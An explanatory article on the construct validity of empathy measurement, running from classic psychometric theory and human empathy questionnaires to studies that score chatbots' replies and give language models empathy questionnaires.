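# Measuring empathy in conversational AI: do the scores have construct validity?

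## What it would mean to measure a chatbot's empathy

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, answer people in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn to generate text from huge collections of it. Close to one in four adults in the United States, and 13% of adolescents, have turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, a 2026 article from the Association for Psychological Science. Researchers and developers therefore score chatbots for empathy. Some give the chatbot questionnaires written for people, some run it through benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), and others ask human raters, users or a second language model to grade its replies. In several studies, participants preferred chatbots' replies to those of physicians, therapists or trained crisis responders.

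Whether these scores measure empathy is a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality, such as empathy or intelligence, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Psychologists have debated the idea for seventy years, mostly with human test-takers in mind, and some aspects of it are harder to apply to chatbots than to people.

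### One reply, four claims

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died last week, that she went back to work this morning and that she spent her lunch break crying in the toilets. The chatbot replies that it is very sorry about her father, that being among colleagues who carry on as normal must feel lonely, and that she is welcome to talk about him. A panel of readers rates the reply from 1 to 5, and the average is 4.2.

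"This reply scores 4.2 for empathy" may mean that the system felt some of the user's grief or cared how she was, which is a claim about its inner state. It may be a claim about ability, meaning that the system is good at working out what people feel and inferred that she was lonely. It may refer only to the wording, since the reply contains a condolence, a named feeling and an invitation to talk. Or it may mean that readers found the reply empathic. Empathic behaviour that can be identified in the words of a reply is called expressed empathy, and a reader's or user's judgement of empathy is called perceived empathy.

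One more fact about the example shows that these claims are distinct. The woman felt guilty because she had put off visiting her father for months, so the system was wrong to infer that she was lonely. The reply's expressed empathy stays the same because its wording hasn't changed. The panel cannot know about the error, so its third-party rating (a rating by people who only read the exchange) remains at 4.2. The woman's own rating, called a recipient rating, might be 2 because the reply missed the point, or 5 because she welcomed any kind word that day. None of this shows whether the system felt anything.

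Some researchers try to settle the matter by defining terms. In *The Illusion of Empathy?*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can feel, express or merely display empathy, while a chatbot can only display it, because expressing a feeling requires having it. They prompted chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, to show empathy towards 65 human identities. The systems displayed as much of it towards people with homophobic views as towards gay people. A score based on wording would correctly treat those displays as equal, but anyone who reads the score as concern for people's welfare would have to explain that result. The term "expressed empathy" is too common to drop, but when applied to a chatbot it has to mean only behaviour visible in the words, whatever lies behind them.

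### Which empathy

The word "empathy" has several meanings, even when applied to people. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when a friend of the bereaved woman becomes sad on hearing her news. Empathic concern is caring about her welfare and wanting to help, and it need not involve sadness. Some papers call it motivational empathy, others sympathy or compassion.

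Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern for others can occur separately. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) report in *Empathy* that autistic people often have difficulties with cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show the opposite pattern. Someone who understands other people's feelings well can also use that understanding to manipulate them. A high score on a test of cognitive empathy therefore doesn't show that a person or machine cares about others.

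Cuff and colleagues collected 43 definitions of empathy from the research literature and compared them clause by clause. Eight define empathy by affect alone, six by cognition alone, and seventeen include both. Eleven conflate empathy with sympathy or leave the boundary unclear. The definitions also disagree on whether empathy is a stable trait or depends on the situation, whether the observer's emotion must match the other person's, and whether helpful behaviour is part of empathy or only follows from it. The search was not exhaustive and covered only English sources, so 43 is a minimum. Hall and Schwartz, who analysed more than 400 research articles from 2001 to 2017, also found enormous variation in how psychologists defined and measured empathy.

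Cuff and colleagues then proposed their own definition, which is hard for a chatbot to meet. They define empathy as an emotional response similar to the emotion the observer perceives and understands in another person, and the observer must recognise that the source of the response lies outside themselves. Because this definition excludes behaviour, the reply to the bereaved woman could be at most a sign of empathy. Understanding without feeling would need another name, and they suggest "empathic understanding". A researcher who starts from a purely cognitive definition could count that understanding as empathy, so two studies could each publish an "empathy score" while measuring different things.

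The psychologist Mark Davis and his co-authors describe this kind of confusion as a jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. They would keep "empathy" only as an umbrella term and have researchers state their claims in narrower words. "When you say AI provides empathy, what does that mean?" Davis asks in the Association for Psychological Science article. Being understood is different from receiving compassion, so a test of one needs different evidence from a test of the other.

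### A score needs a theory around it

Construct validity entered psychology in the early 1950s, when an American Psychological Association committee was drafting standards for tests. At the time, researchers usually checked a test for criterion validity, meaning that its scores should predict an outcome that the construct ought to influence, as an aptitude test should predict job performance. For qualities such as anxiety, there was no outcome that everyone would accept as a definitive measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed validating such tests through a "nomological network", a set of stated laws that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe.

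Their worked example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together they support the interpretation that the test measures anxiety, provided that a theory of anxiety predicts the high correlations and does not predict correlations where the data show none.

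A nomological network for a chatbot's cognitive empathy might include three predictions, each of which could prove false: a high-scoring system names feelings that users then confirm, it responds differently to two people who use similar words but feel differently, and its score does not rise merely because its replies get longer.

Several of Cronbach and Meehl's warnings apply to chatbots almost unchanged. They noted that when psychiatrists rate a patient as compulsively rigid, nobody intends the trait to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". The panel's 4.2 is, on its face, social stimulus value to readers, and treating it as a quality of the system requires further argument. They also repeated the point that a test keeps its validity if coaching improves a pupil's thinking in school as well as the score, but was a poor measure if only the score improves. Developers commonly tune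 chatbots on people's preferences between replies, which is a kind of coaching, so the same question applies to any empathy score that tuning raises.

They also argue that a construct can be publicly validated only when the people who use it accept substantially the same network, which bears on the 43 definitions. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works may convince the other that it fails. Disputes over whether a chatbot "has empathy" are often like this, and more data of the same sort will not resolve them.

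### Reliability and the limit it sets

Before asking what a score measures, a researcher has to know how much of it is repeatable. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, splits every observed score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that belongs to true scores:

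reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Reliability is the share of the variance in grades that would recur if the panel graded the same replies again. If the grades for 200 replies have a variance of 0.50, and 0.30 of that would recur, the reliability is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The other 0.20 is noise from raters' tiredness, moods and slips. Reliability also depends on how much the replies differ. If the same panel graded 200 replies from chatbots that all write alike, so that the recurring variance shrank to 0.05 while the noise stayed at 0.20, reliability would drop to 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20.

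The term "true score" is misleading, because a true score includes everything that repeats across measurements, whether or not we want to measure it. If a grader always gives long replies an extra point, the formula counts that habit as signal. High reliability therefore doesn't show that the scores are valid.

Low reliability does limit what any validity study can find, because noise weakens correlations:

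observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If an empathy score has a reliability of 0.60 and a measure of users' wellbeing has a reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation between them would be about 0.65 (√(0.60 × 0.70)) even if the true scores correlated perfectly. If the true scores correlate at 0.50, the observed correlation in a large study will be about 0.32. A modest correlation between two empathy measures may therefore reflect noise rather than disagreement, and a researcher cannot tell which without knowing both reliabilities. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. That assumption fails when the same rater fills in both scales in one sitting, and the shared error can raise the observed correlation.

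### Empathy, politeness and the matrix

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) turned the idea of a network into a practical check. A valid measure needs convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with other measures of the same construct. It also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. To check both, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

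The figures below are invented. Human readers and an LLM judge (a large language model used to score replies) each grade a set of chatbot replies for empathy and politeness. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Empathy, readers | Politeness, readers | Empathy, LLM judge | Politeness, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, readers | (0.80) | | | |
| Politeness, readers | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
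| Empathy, LLM judge | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.90) | |
| Politeness, LLM judge | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | (0.92) |

The readers' and the judge's empathy grades correlate at 0.45, which looks respectable as convergent validity on its own, but Campbell and Fiske's criteria also require comparing it with other correlations. It should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and it barely does, since those are 0.40 and 0.38. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but it is well below them. Empathy and politeness grades correlate at 0.65 for the readers and 0.75 for the judge. Noise cannot explain the gap, because with these reliabilities the two sets of empathy grades could have correlated as high as 0.85. Most of what the graders share on empathy could be a general impression that a reply is nice. Campbell and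 Fiske's remaining requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can only be tested with three or more traits.

Failures like this one are common. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske traced such patterns to method variance, the part of a score that comes from how it is measured, and to halo effects, where a good overall impression raises every rating. A test of social intelligence, an older relative of today's empathy tests, also failed. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so the data gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate quality.

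Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Two LLM judges built on related models and given the same instructions are near the reliability end, so their agreement is little evidence that they measure empathy.

### Does validity belong to the interpretation or to the test?

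Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick extended the principles to scores that describe groups, situations and objects, including the quality of artistic products. A chatbot's reply fits in that list. Messick also treated validity as a property of the meaning someone gives to a score, not of the test. With the same panel and the same replies, the 4.2 can be well supported as a statement about wording, poorly supported as a statement about ability, and unsupported as a statement about feeling. Messick (1990) describes validity in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* as "a matter of degree, not all or none".

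Messick described two ways that interpreting a test score can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow, such as an empathy test that asks only for the names of emotions. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something other than the construct, such as the length of a reply. This can make a test too easy for test-takers who already know the material or pick up extraneous clues. A language model that has seen thousands of condolence messages could easily have this advantage.

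What counts as irrelevant depends on what a score is claimed to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, warm phrasing contaminates a score for cognitive empathy but is part of what a score for expressed empathy should measure. The criticism that an empathy score is "only style" therefore can't be judged without knowing which kind of empathy the score is claimed to measure.

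Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this apparatus. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations with other measures are at best evidence that these two conditions hold. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some form of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that successful theories describe real things. The assumption that the attribute exists may be more widespread than the dispute suggests, since Zhao (2022), in *Measuring the non-existent*, argues that the popular theories of measurement and validity all start by supposing that there is something to measure.

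The two positions differ most over the inner state of a system that may feel nothing. On the strict definition, if chatbots have no feelings, no test of their affective empathy is valid, however well its scores correlate with other things. The causal condition would also fail if a chatbot did feel something but its words came from training that had nothing to do with the feeling. Messick's position does not exclude interpreting scores as evidence of an inner state in advance, but whoever proposes that interpretation must rule out rival explanations. The psychologist Mark Thornton, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science article, offers a strong one. He holds that language models blend the supportive language of countless people, much as averaging many guesses cancels individual errors. That would produce high ratings without any feeling in the system.

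An ability to infer feelings, by contrast, can exist in a machine that feels nothing, and it can cause differences in scores, so a valid test of it is possible under either position. The natural check is empathic accuracy, which is how closely an inference matches the person's own report. Cronbach and Meehl described a problem with this kind of measure in 1955. Many studies of the time defined empathy as success in predicting how a briefly observed stranger would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so they were not evidence that the judge could read a particular person. Similarly, "lonely" is a sensible guess for almost anyone back at work a week after a death, so only cases where the sensible guess is wrong, like that of the guilty daughter, can show whether a system reads the individual.

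The wording of a reply plainly exists, and a test of expressed empathy can meet the strict definition if the features that define expressed empathy, rather than length or formatting, cause the scores to differ. Perceived empathy also exists, in the reader, and a rating is a fairly direct report of it. But perceived empathy depends on both the reader and the reply, and a ranking of chatbots by average rating treats it as a property of the chatbot.

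Messick counted the social consequences of using a test among the evidence for its validity. In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) argue that this conflates what is true, what the evidence supports and what people ought to do. They write that IQ tests do not become better measurements because their use has advanced society. This distinction is useful for chatbots whichever definition of validity one prefers. A reply may comfort the bereaved woman and be worth having for that reason, but her comfort would not show that the score of 4.2 measured empathy.

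### What benchmark builders check

Language-model researchers took up these standards late. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in general, not only those for social skills. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and filtered them by keyword and with a language model. Then 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark.

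Of those benchmarks, 78.2% included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of these definitions were for a contested concept. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of another benchmark for a similar quality, which is the minimum requirement for showing convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether a chatbot that scores 4.2 differs from one that scores 4.0.

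The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Neither weakness is large enough to overturn the main finding that nearly every paper had at least one shortcoming.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, checking whether models have already seen the test items, analysing errors and openly justifying the benchmark's validity. Each comes with a checklist, and two of the items bear directly on empathy. If a quality has components, as 61.2% of the reviewed benchmarks assumed theirs did, builders should measure each one separately. Otherwise, a system that names feelings well but shows little concern could receive a single middling score. Builders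 should also test for skills that the task requires but the construct does not include. For the bereaved woman's chatbot, that means finding out how a reply with the same polite phrasing but no grasp of her situation would have scored.

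## What the measurement of human empathy has shown

Psychologists knew long before language models that a single empathy score can combine several qualities. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, criticised earlier questionnaires for adding together answers about understanding people and answers about reacting to them emotionally. A widely used test for children also mixed the two. Children looked at pictures of another child in various circumstances and then reported their own feelings. A low score could mean that a child had misread the picture or had read it correctly but felt nothing, and the score could not distinguish these cases.

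Davis's alternative, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has become one of the most common empathy questionnaires. Respondents rate 28 statements, seven for each of four subscales, from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well). The examples below come from a page on the *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* at Eckerd College, where Davis worked.

| Subscale | What its items cover | Example |
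|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Trying to see things from other people's point of view | Imagining how things look to a friend, in order to understand the friend better |
| Fantasy | Putting oneself into fictional situations | Imagining, while reading a story, how one would feel if its events happened to oneself |
| Empathic concern | Sympathy and compassion for people in difficulty | "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" |
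| Personal distress | Anxiety and discomfort when others are in extreme distress | "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me" |

Perspective taking is a form of cognitive empathy, but no subscale matches affective empathy. Personal distress is different, though it may look similar, because someone who panics at the scene of an accident feels their own fear and not the victim's pain.

Davis expected people who often take others' perspectives to feel less personal distress, so adding the two subscales together partly cancels them out. Researchers still report totals that include both. *Factors associated with empathy among medical students*, for example, reports a total between 26 and 130 from a Portuguese version of the questionnaire, alongside the four subscales.

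### One factor, four or five

Factor analysis can test whether the items fall into four groups by identifying sets of items, called factors, on which people's answers rise and fall together. Davis found four factors in the answers of 427 psychology students, and they were nearly the same for men and women. Later researchers proposed one, two, three or five factors, and some placed a general empathy factor above Davis's four.

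Raimondi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Empathy*, tried to settle the dispute by pooling 15 studies with 11,381 participants (their abstract gives eleven studies and 9,470). They judged the rival models partly by the comparative fit index, on which 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 is good. A model with a single empathy factor scored 0.52, one with separate cognitive and affective factors scored 0.68, and Davis's four-factor model scored 0.93. The best model, at 0.95, had the same four factors as Davis's, but with one item, "When I see someone get hurt, I tend to remain calm", moved from personal distress to empathic concern.

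The support for exactly four factors is weaker than these figures suggest. Few studies publish the correlations between individual items, so Raimondi and colleagues reconstructed them from each study's published factor solution. Most of those solutions had four factors, which favors four-factor models, and they acknowledge that the fit may look better than it is. They also entered a zero wherever a study had omitted a loading or a correlation between factors, which can make the subscales look more independent than they are. In their best model, perspective taking and empathic concern correlate at only 0.21. Large studies cited by Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, found correlations between 0.47 and 0.58, and in one of them the two qualities formed a single factor.

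A single factor also fit worst in a French study of 322 people that analysed the original answers, so its poor result doesn't depend on the rebuilding. One factor scored 0.33, two scored 0.40 and Davis's four scored 0.81, none of which is an acceptable fit. Raimondi and colleagues estimate the subscales' reliability at between 0.62 and 0.73, so roughly 30% to 40% of the variation in subscale scores is error, although some individual studies found reliabilities above 0.75.

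### Items about something else

Even a stable set of factors would not show that they measure empathy. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004), in *The Empathy Quotient*, called Davis's questionnaire the best available but suspected that it measured more than empathy. The fantasy subscale includes an item about daydreaming, and the distress subscale has one about feeling ill at ease in emergencies. Such items may measure imagination or emotional self-control, which could correlate with empathy without being part of it. The two researchers raised a similar objection to an older scale of emotional empathy, whose developers had suggested that it might measure how easily people become aroused by their surroundings in general.

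The developers of one questionnaire reviewed 150 items from four existing ones, including Davis's, and accepted only 65 as valid measures of empathy, according to *A bidimensional measure of empathy* (Innamorati, Ebisch and colleagues, 2019). The paper also notes that scores from different empathy questionnaires generally correlate weakly with each other. For emotional empathy at least, this is probably because existing questionnaires differ widely in content and none separately measures more than one or two narrow aspects, according to Murphy's *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies* (2019).

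Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright's questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient, has 40 empathy items and 20 fillers. They tried to sort the items into cognitive and affective ones but gave up because the two occur together in most instances of empathy. They therefore report one total out of 80, the kind of score that Davis had designed his questionnaire to avoid. The field's two dominant questionnaires thus differ on whether a person has one level of empathy or several.

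### Self-report against performance

These questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, but cognitive empathy is an ability, so researchers can also test it with tasks. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people see photographs of the area around the eyes and choose a word for what each person is thinking or feeling. In an empathic accuracy task, they watch someone on video recount an event and rate how that person felt from moment to moment.

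If questionnaires measured cognitive empathy ability, people who rated themselves highly would do better on tasks that test it. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-reported cognitive empathy explained about 1% of the variance in task performance, a correlation of about 0.10. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on the questionnaire has a 53% chance of being in the top half on the task, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

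Murphy and Lilienfeld also found that questionnaires of affective empathy predicted performance on the cognitive tasks about as well as questionnaires of cognitive empathy did. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the cognitive questionnaires therefore fail on discriminant as well as convergent validity. The results didn't differ reliably between children and adults, between clinical or forensic samples and others, or between tasks using one sense and tasks using several. Publication bias had little effect on the results.

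Measurement error cannot explain a correlation this low. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.68 (Raimondi and colleagues' estimate for perspective taking) and an assumed task reliability of 0.60, perfectly correlated true scores would produce an observed correlation of about 0.64.

An earlier meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues in 2009 had found an average correlation of 0.12. Results across the two meta-analyses ranged from −0.24 to 0.48, however, so averaging may have hidden real relations between particular scales and particular tasks. Sunahara and colleagues tested this idea with data on 2,376 people from three studies. They separately measured perspective taking, the tendency to catch other people's positive emotions, and the tendency to catch their negative ones. Their tasks included tests of recognising emotions in body movements, empathic accuracy, and how closely viewers' own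 feelings followed a speaker's. They found little evidence that any of the questionnaire scores predicted performance on any of the tasks. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation, at least for the body-movement task, where a sample of 1,756 people gave them a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as 1% of the variance.

A questionnaire on alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, predicted people's performance on tests of social ability better than the empathy scales did, though those scales ask how people respond to others. Self-report therefore has some use in this area.

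*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* provides a small version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, using a questionnaire and a task that each have a cognitive and an affective part. The two affective scores correlated at 0.31 and the two cognitive scores at −0.06. The questionnaire's cognitive score correlated more strongly with the task's affective score (0.25) than with its cognitive score. Even the 0.31 correlation may partly reflect shared method, because the affective part of such a task typically asks people to rate their own response to photographs.

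### Tendency, ability and the faults of the tasks

Defenders of the questionnaires reply that they were meant to measure tendencies, not ability. A perspective-taking item measures how often someone tries to see another person's side, whereas a task measures how well they do it when told to. A weak correlation between the two would not discredit either measure, just as people who jog every day are not necessarily fast runners. Sunahara and colleagues add that people probably answer questions about their general tendencies from settled beliefs about themselves, not from memories of particular occasions.

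This reply works only for some scales. Other questionnaires ask people how easily they understand what others think and feel, which is a question about ability. Murphy and Lilienfeld found that these ability scales predicted performance no better than scales of tendency did. For the ability scales, the more plausible explanation is that people have little insight into how well they read others. Scales of tendency have a problem too, as Sunahara and colleagues cite evidence that trait scores also diverge from the empathy people report in daily life.

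The tasks may also be at fault. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a scoping review, says the 1% figure could mean that people judge their own empathy poorly or that the two methods capture very different constructs. It adds that nobody knows how laboratory tasks relate to behaviour in real settings. Some early tasks had obvious flaws. One "Empathy Test" from 1947 asked people to estimate how groups such as factory workers would rank types of music, including waltzes and polkas. Davis thought it more likely tested general knowledge than empathy. In another task, people guessed how others in a group had rated them, and they could look accurate just because everyone kept to the middle of the scale.

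Newer tasks avoid these flaws, but a low correlation between a questionnaire and a task cannot show which of them is wrong. It does show that one cannot substitute for the other, although many published studies have used them that way.

### Conclusions drawn before validation

Research on autism shows how conclusions about empathy can go beyond the evidence for a measure. In their first study with the Empathy Quotient, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright found that 81% of 90 autistic adults scored 30 or less out of 80, compared with 12% of 90 adults matched for age and sex. They concluded that the questionnaire revealed an empathy deficit. That conclusion requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of empathy tend to give the same answers regardless of their group. If one group finds the items harder to interpret, its scores can differ for that reason alone.

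Harrison, Brownlow and colleagues (2020), in *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, reviewed the evidence for 19 self-report measures, ten of them versions of the Empathy Quotient. They recommend against using five of the measures because they found high-quality evidence that at least one important property of each was inadequate. The evidence for the other 14 had notable gaps. Researchers had used only five of the 19 with autistic people, and the review found no test of invariance in autistic samples for any of these.

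The wording of these questionnaires gives reason to doubt measurement invariance between autistic and non-autistic people. Harrison and colleagues estimate that about four in ten items in both the Empathy Quotient and Davis's questionnaire contain non-literal phrases, such as being "touched" by things. Many autistic people find these phrases harder to interpret, so they may be less likely to agree with the items. Whether autistic people score lower also depends on the subscale. In studies using Davis's questionnaire, autistic adults scored lower than non-autistic adults on perspective taking and about the same on empathic concern. In one study they scored higher on personal distress, which would count as more empathy if the subscales were simply added together.

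The reported difference could still be real, and Harrison and colleagues expect that real differences exist. But people have already acted on the scores and the stereotype they support. Autistic adults have reported stigma and restricted careers because others assumed they lacked empathy, and some said clinicians had refused them a diagnosis solely because they showed empathy. Invariance is also required when researchers give these questionnaires to language models and compare the totals with human norms.

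### Feeling empathy and showing it

A person may also feel empathy, or be good at reading others, and still respond badly. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. In their experiment, Lend an Ear, 968 adults in the United States each held three short text conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model played someone in trouble, such as a woman who had lost her job or a man whose father had just died. Participants filled in two measures of trait empathy before the first conversation and rated their own responses after each one. Between conversations, some received written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short instructional videos, some got both, and a control group got neither.

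GPT-4o also scored the resulting 2,904 conversations on six behaviours, each from 1 to 5. The overall score adds a participant's ratings for encouraging the partner to say more, validating feelings and demonstrating understanding. It then subtracts the ratings for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

Trait empathy explained between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variance in these scores. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy" effect: people feel empathy but struggle to express it. Noise again doesn't fully explain the weak relationship. Even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.40, the 0.4% figure would imply a true correlation of about 0.16.

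Participants' reports on the conversations they had just finished were hardly more informative. Their ratings of how much they had empathised with the partner's feelings explained 0.1% of the variance in the model's scores. About 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but by the model's scores, 9% had done so effectively. Self-ratings matched the model's scores most closely for encouraging the partner to say more, perhaps because people can remember whether they asked questions, but even there the ratings explained only 2.7% of the variance.

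One participant's transcripts illustrate the gap. In the first conversation, the partner's mother had just received a cancer diagnosis. The participant replied that their own mother had received one the year before, advised the partner to take leave from work, and described travelling 1,500 miles to spend a month at home. Under the six behaviours, this reply counts as giving advice and talking about oneself. After coaching, the same participant asked a grieving partner for his fondest memory of his father, and was among those who improved most in the experiment. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the participant cared less the first time. Kumar and colleagues write that such missteps often come from a sincere wish to help.

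On average, the AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations (about 2.9 points), and the videos raised it by 0.55 standard deviations. The coaching did not try to change what participants felt. However, the coach and the judge were the same model using the same framework, so participants may partly have learned what earns a high score from this judge. To check, Kumar and colleagues showed pairs of conversations to 150 people and asked which would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, these readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points, and 93% when it was ten. Larger score differences therefore reflect something that human readers also notice. It remains unknown whether a person in distress would have felt helped, because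 every recipient was a language model.

The claim about trait empathy is broader than the evidence for it. One of the two trait measures was a single item, "I am an empathetic person". The other had seven items, mostly about catching other people's feelings, such as feeling pain in one's own leg when a film character injures theirs. In earlier research cited by Sunahara and colleagues, the developers of that scale found that this tendency is unrelated or negatively related to helpful behaviour after accounting for concern and perspective taking. Kumar and colleagues measured neither of those as a trait, so their experiment does not show whether people with more concern for others respond better. The experiment also involved strangers and a partner that participants knew was artificial, and people may respond differently to a friend.

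### Stating the target first

The near-zero result from Lend an Ear supports using the six-behaviour score to measure conversational skill. It is evidence of discriminant validity, since a skill score shouldn't rise merely because someone reacts strongly to films. The same result is strong evidence against using the score to measure how much a speaker feels. Similarly, Murphy and Lilienfeld's 1% figure rules out using a perspective-taking questionnaire as a clinical test of ability. A researcher could still use the questionnaire to study how often people try to see another side, but should compare it with daily records rather than tests of ability.

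Studies that rank chatbots above people on empathy need to be equally precise about what they measured. A chatbot that validates feelings more often and gives less unsolicited advice has outperformed people at a skill that many people can improve with a few minutes of coaching. The ranking does not show that the people cared or understood less. Researchers who publish an empathy score need to say whether it represents a tendency, an ability, a feeling or a way of replying, because otherwise no result could count against it.

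## Empathy questionnaires and emotion tests taken by the model

Researchers have given chatbots both empathy questionnaires, on which the model describes itself, and ability tests, which are scored against an answer key. These two kinds of measure agree poorly in people. Language models tend to score lower than people on the questionnaires and higher on tests of emotional understanding.

### Scoring zero for empathy

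Respondents to the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire rate how often each of 16 statements applies to them, from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). One item, quoted in *The association positive and negative empathy have with depressive symptoms*, is "When someone else is feeling excited, I tend to get excited too". Another, "Other people's misfortunes do not disturb me a great deal", describes a lack of empathy, so its scale is reversed and "never" scores 4 points.

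A language model answers an empathy questionnaire item with whatever its training makes likely, which may be a number or a statement that an AI has no feelings. If the model refuses to give a number, researchers have to decide how to score the refusal.

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave the questionnaire to 11 models in 2024 and asked them to respond as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14 out of 64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Five models, including Copilot, scored 0. Psychology undergraduates in an earlier study averaged about 44. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have much lower affective empathy than people and attribute the gap to a lack of genuine emotional experience.

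The questionnaire's scoring makes that reading doubtful. Eight of the 16 items are reverse-scored, so a respondent who gives the same answer to every item gets 32. A correctly calculated score of 0 requires "never" for every empathic statement and "always" for every callous one. Copilot is unlikely to have described itself that way, since it scored between 3 and 4 out of 4 on each part of a test about characters' lies and misunderstandings. More plausibly, refusals counted as zero, or "never" earned no points even on the reverse-scored items. The paper's main text describes the score only as the sum of the scale answers and leaves further detail to a supplement.

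An older model scored far higher on the same questionnaire. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023) report that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 41, close to the average of 44 for male students. ChatGPT had answered in prose, so three annotators chose the scale option that best matched each answer. The researchers also tried software for this step, but it chose the right option for only 70 of 182 answers. If both totals measured empathy, the drop would mean that OpenAI's models lost two thirds of their empathy in about a year, but a change in how researchers collected and scored the answers could also produce it.

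The same model's results also varied by questionnaire. ChatGPT scored 0.3 standard deviations below the average for men on the Toronto questionnaire, 1.9 below on the empathic concern subscale of Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, and 2.2 below on the Perth Empathy Scale.

### Willingness to claim an inner life

Differences between models' questionnaire scores may largely reflect how readily each model describes itself as having experiences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for humans, on subjects from anxiety to political attitudes, to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component shared across the questionnaires explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores.

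Scores on Davis's empathy questionnaire correlated with this component at 0.946 (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary here), and scores on a mindfulness questionnaire at 0.938. Given these correlations, the two questionnaires' scores must correlate with each other at 0.77 or more. This is poor discriminant validity by Campbell and Fiske's standards, because a model's mindfulness score would largely predict its empathy score.

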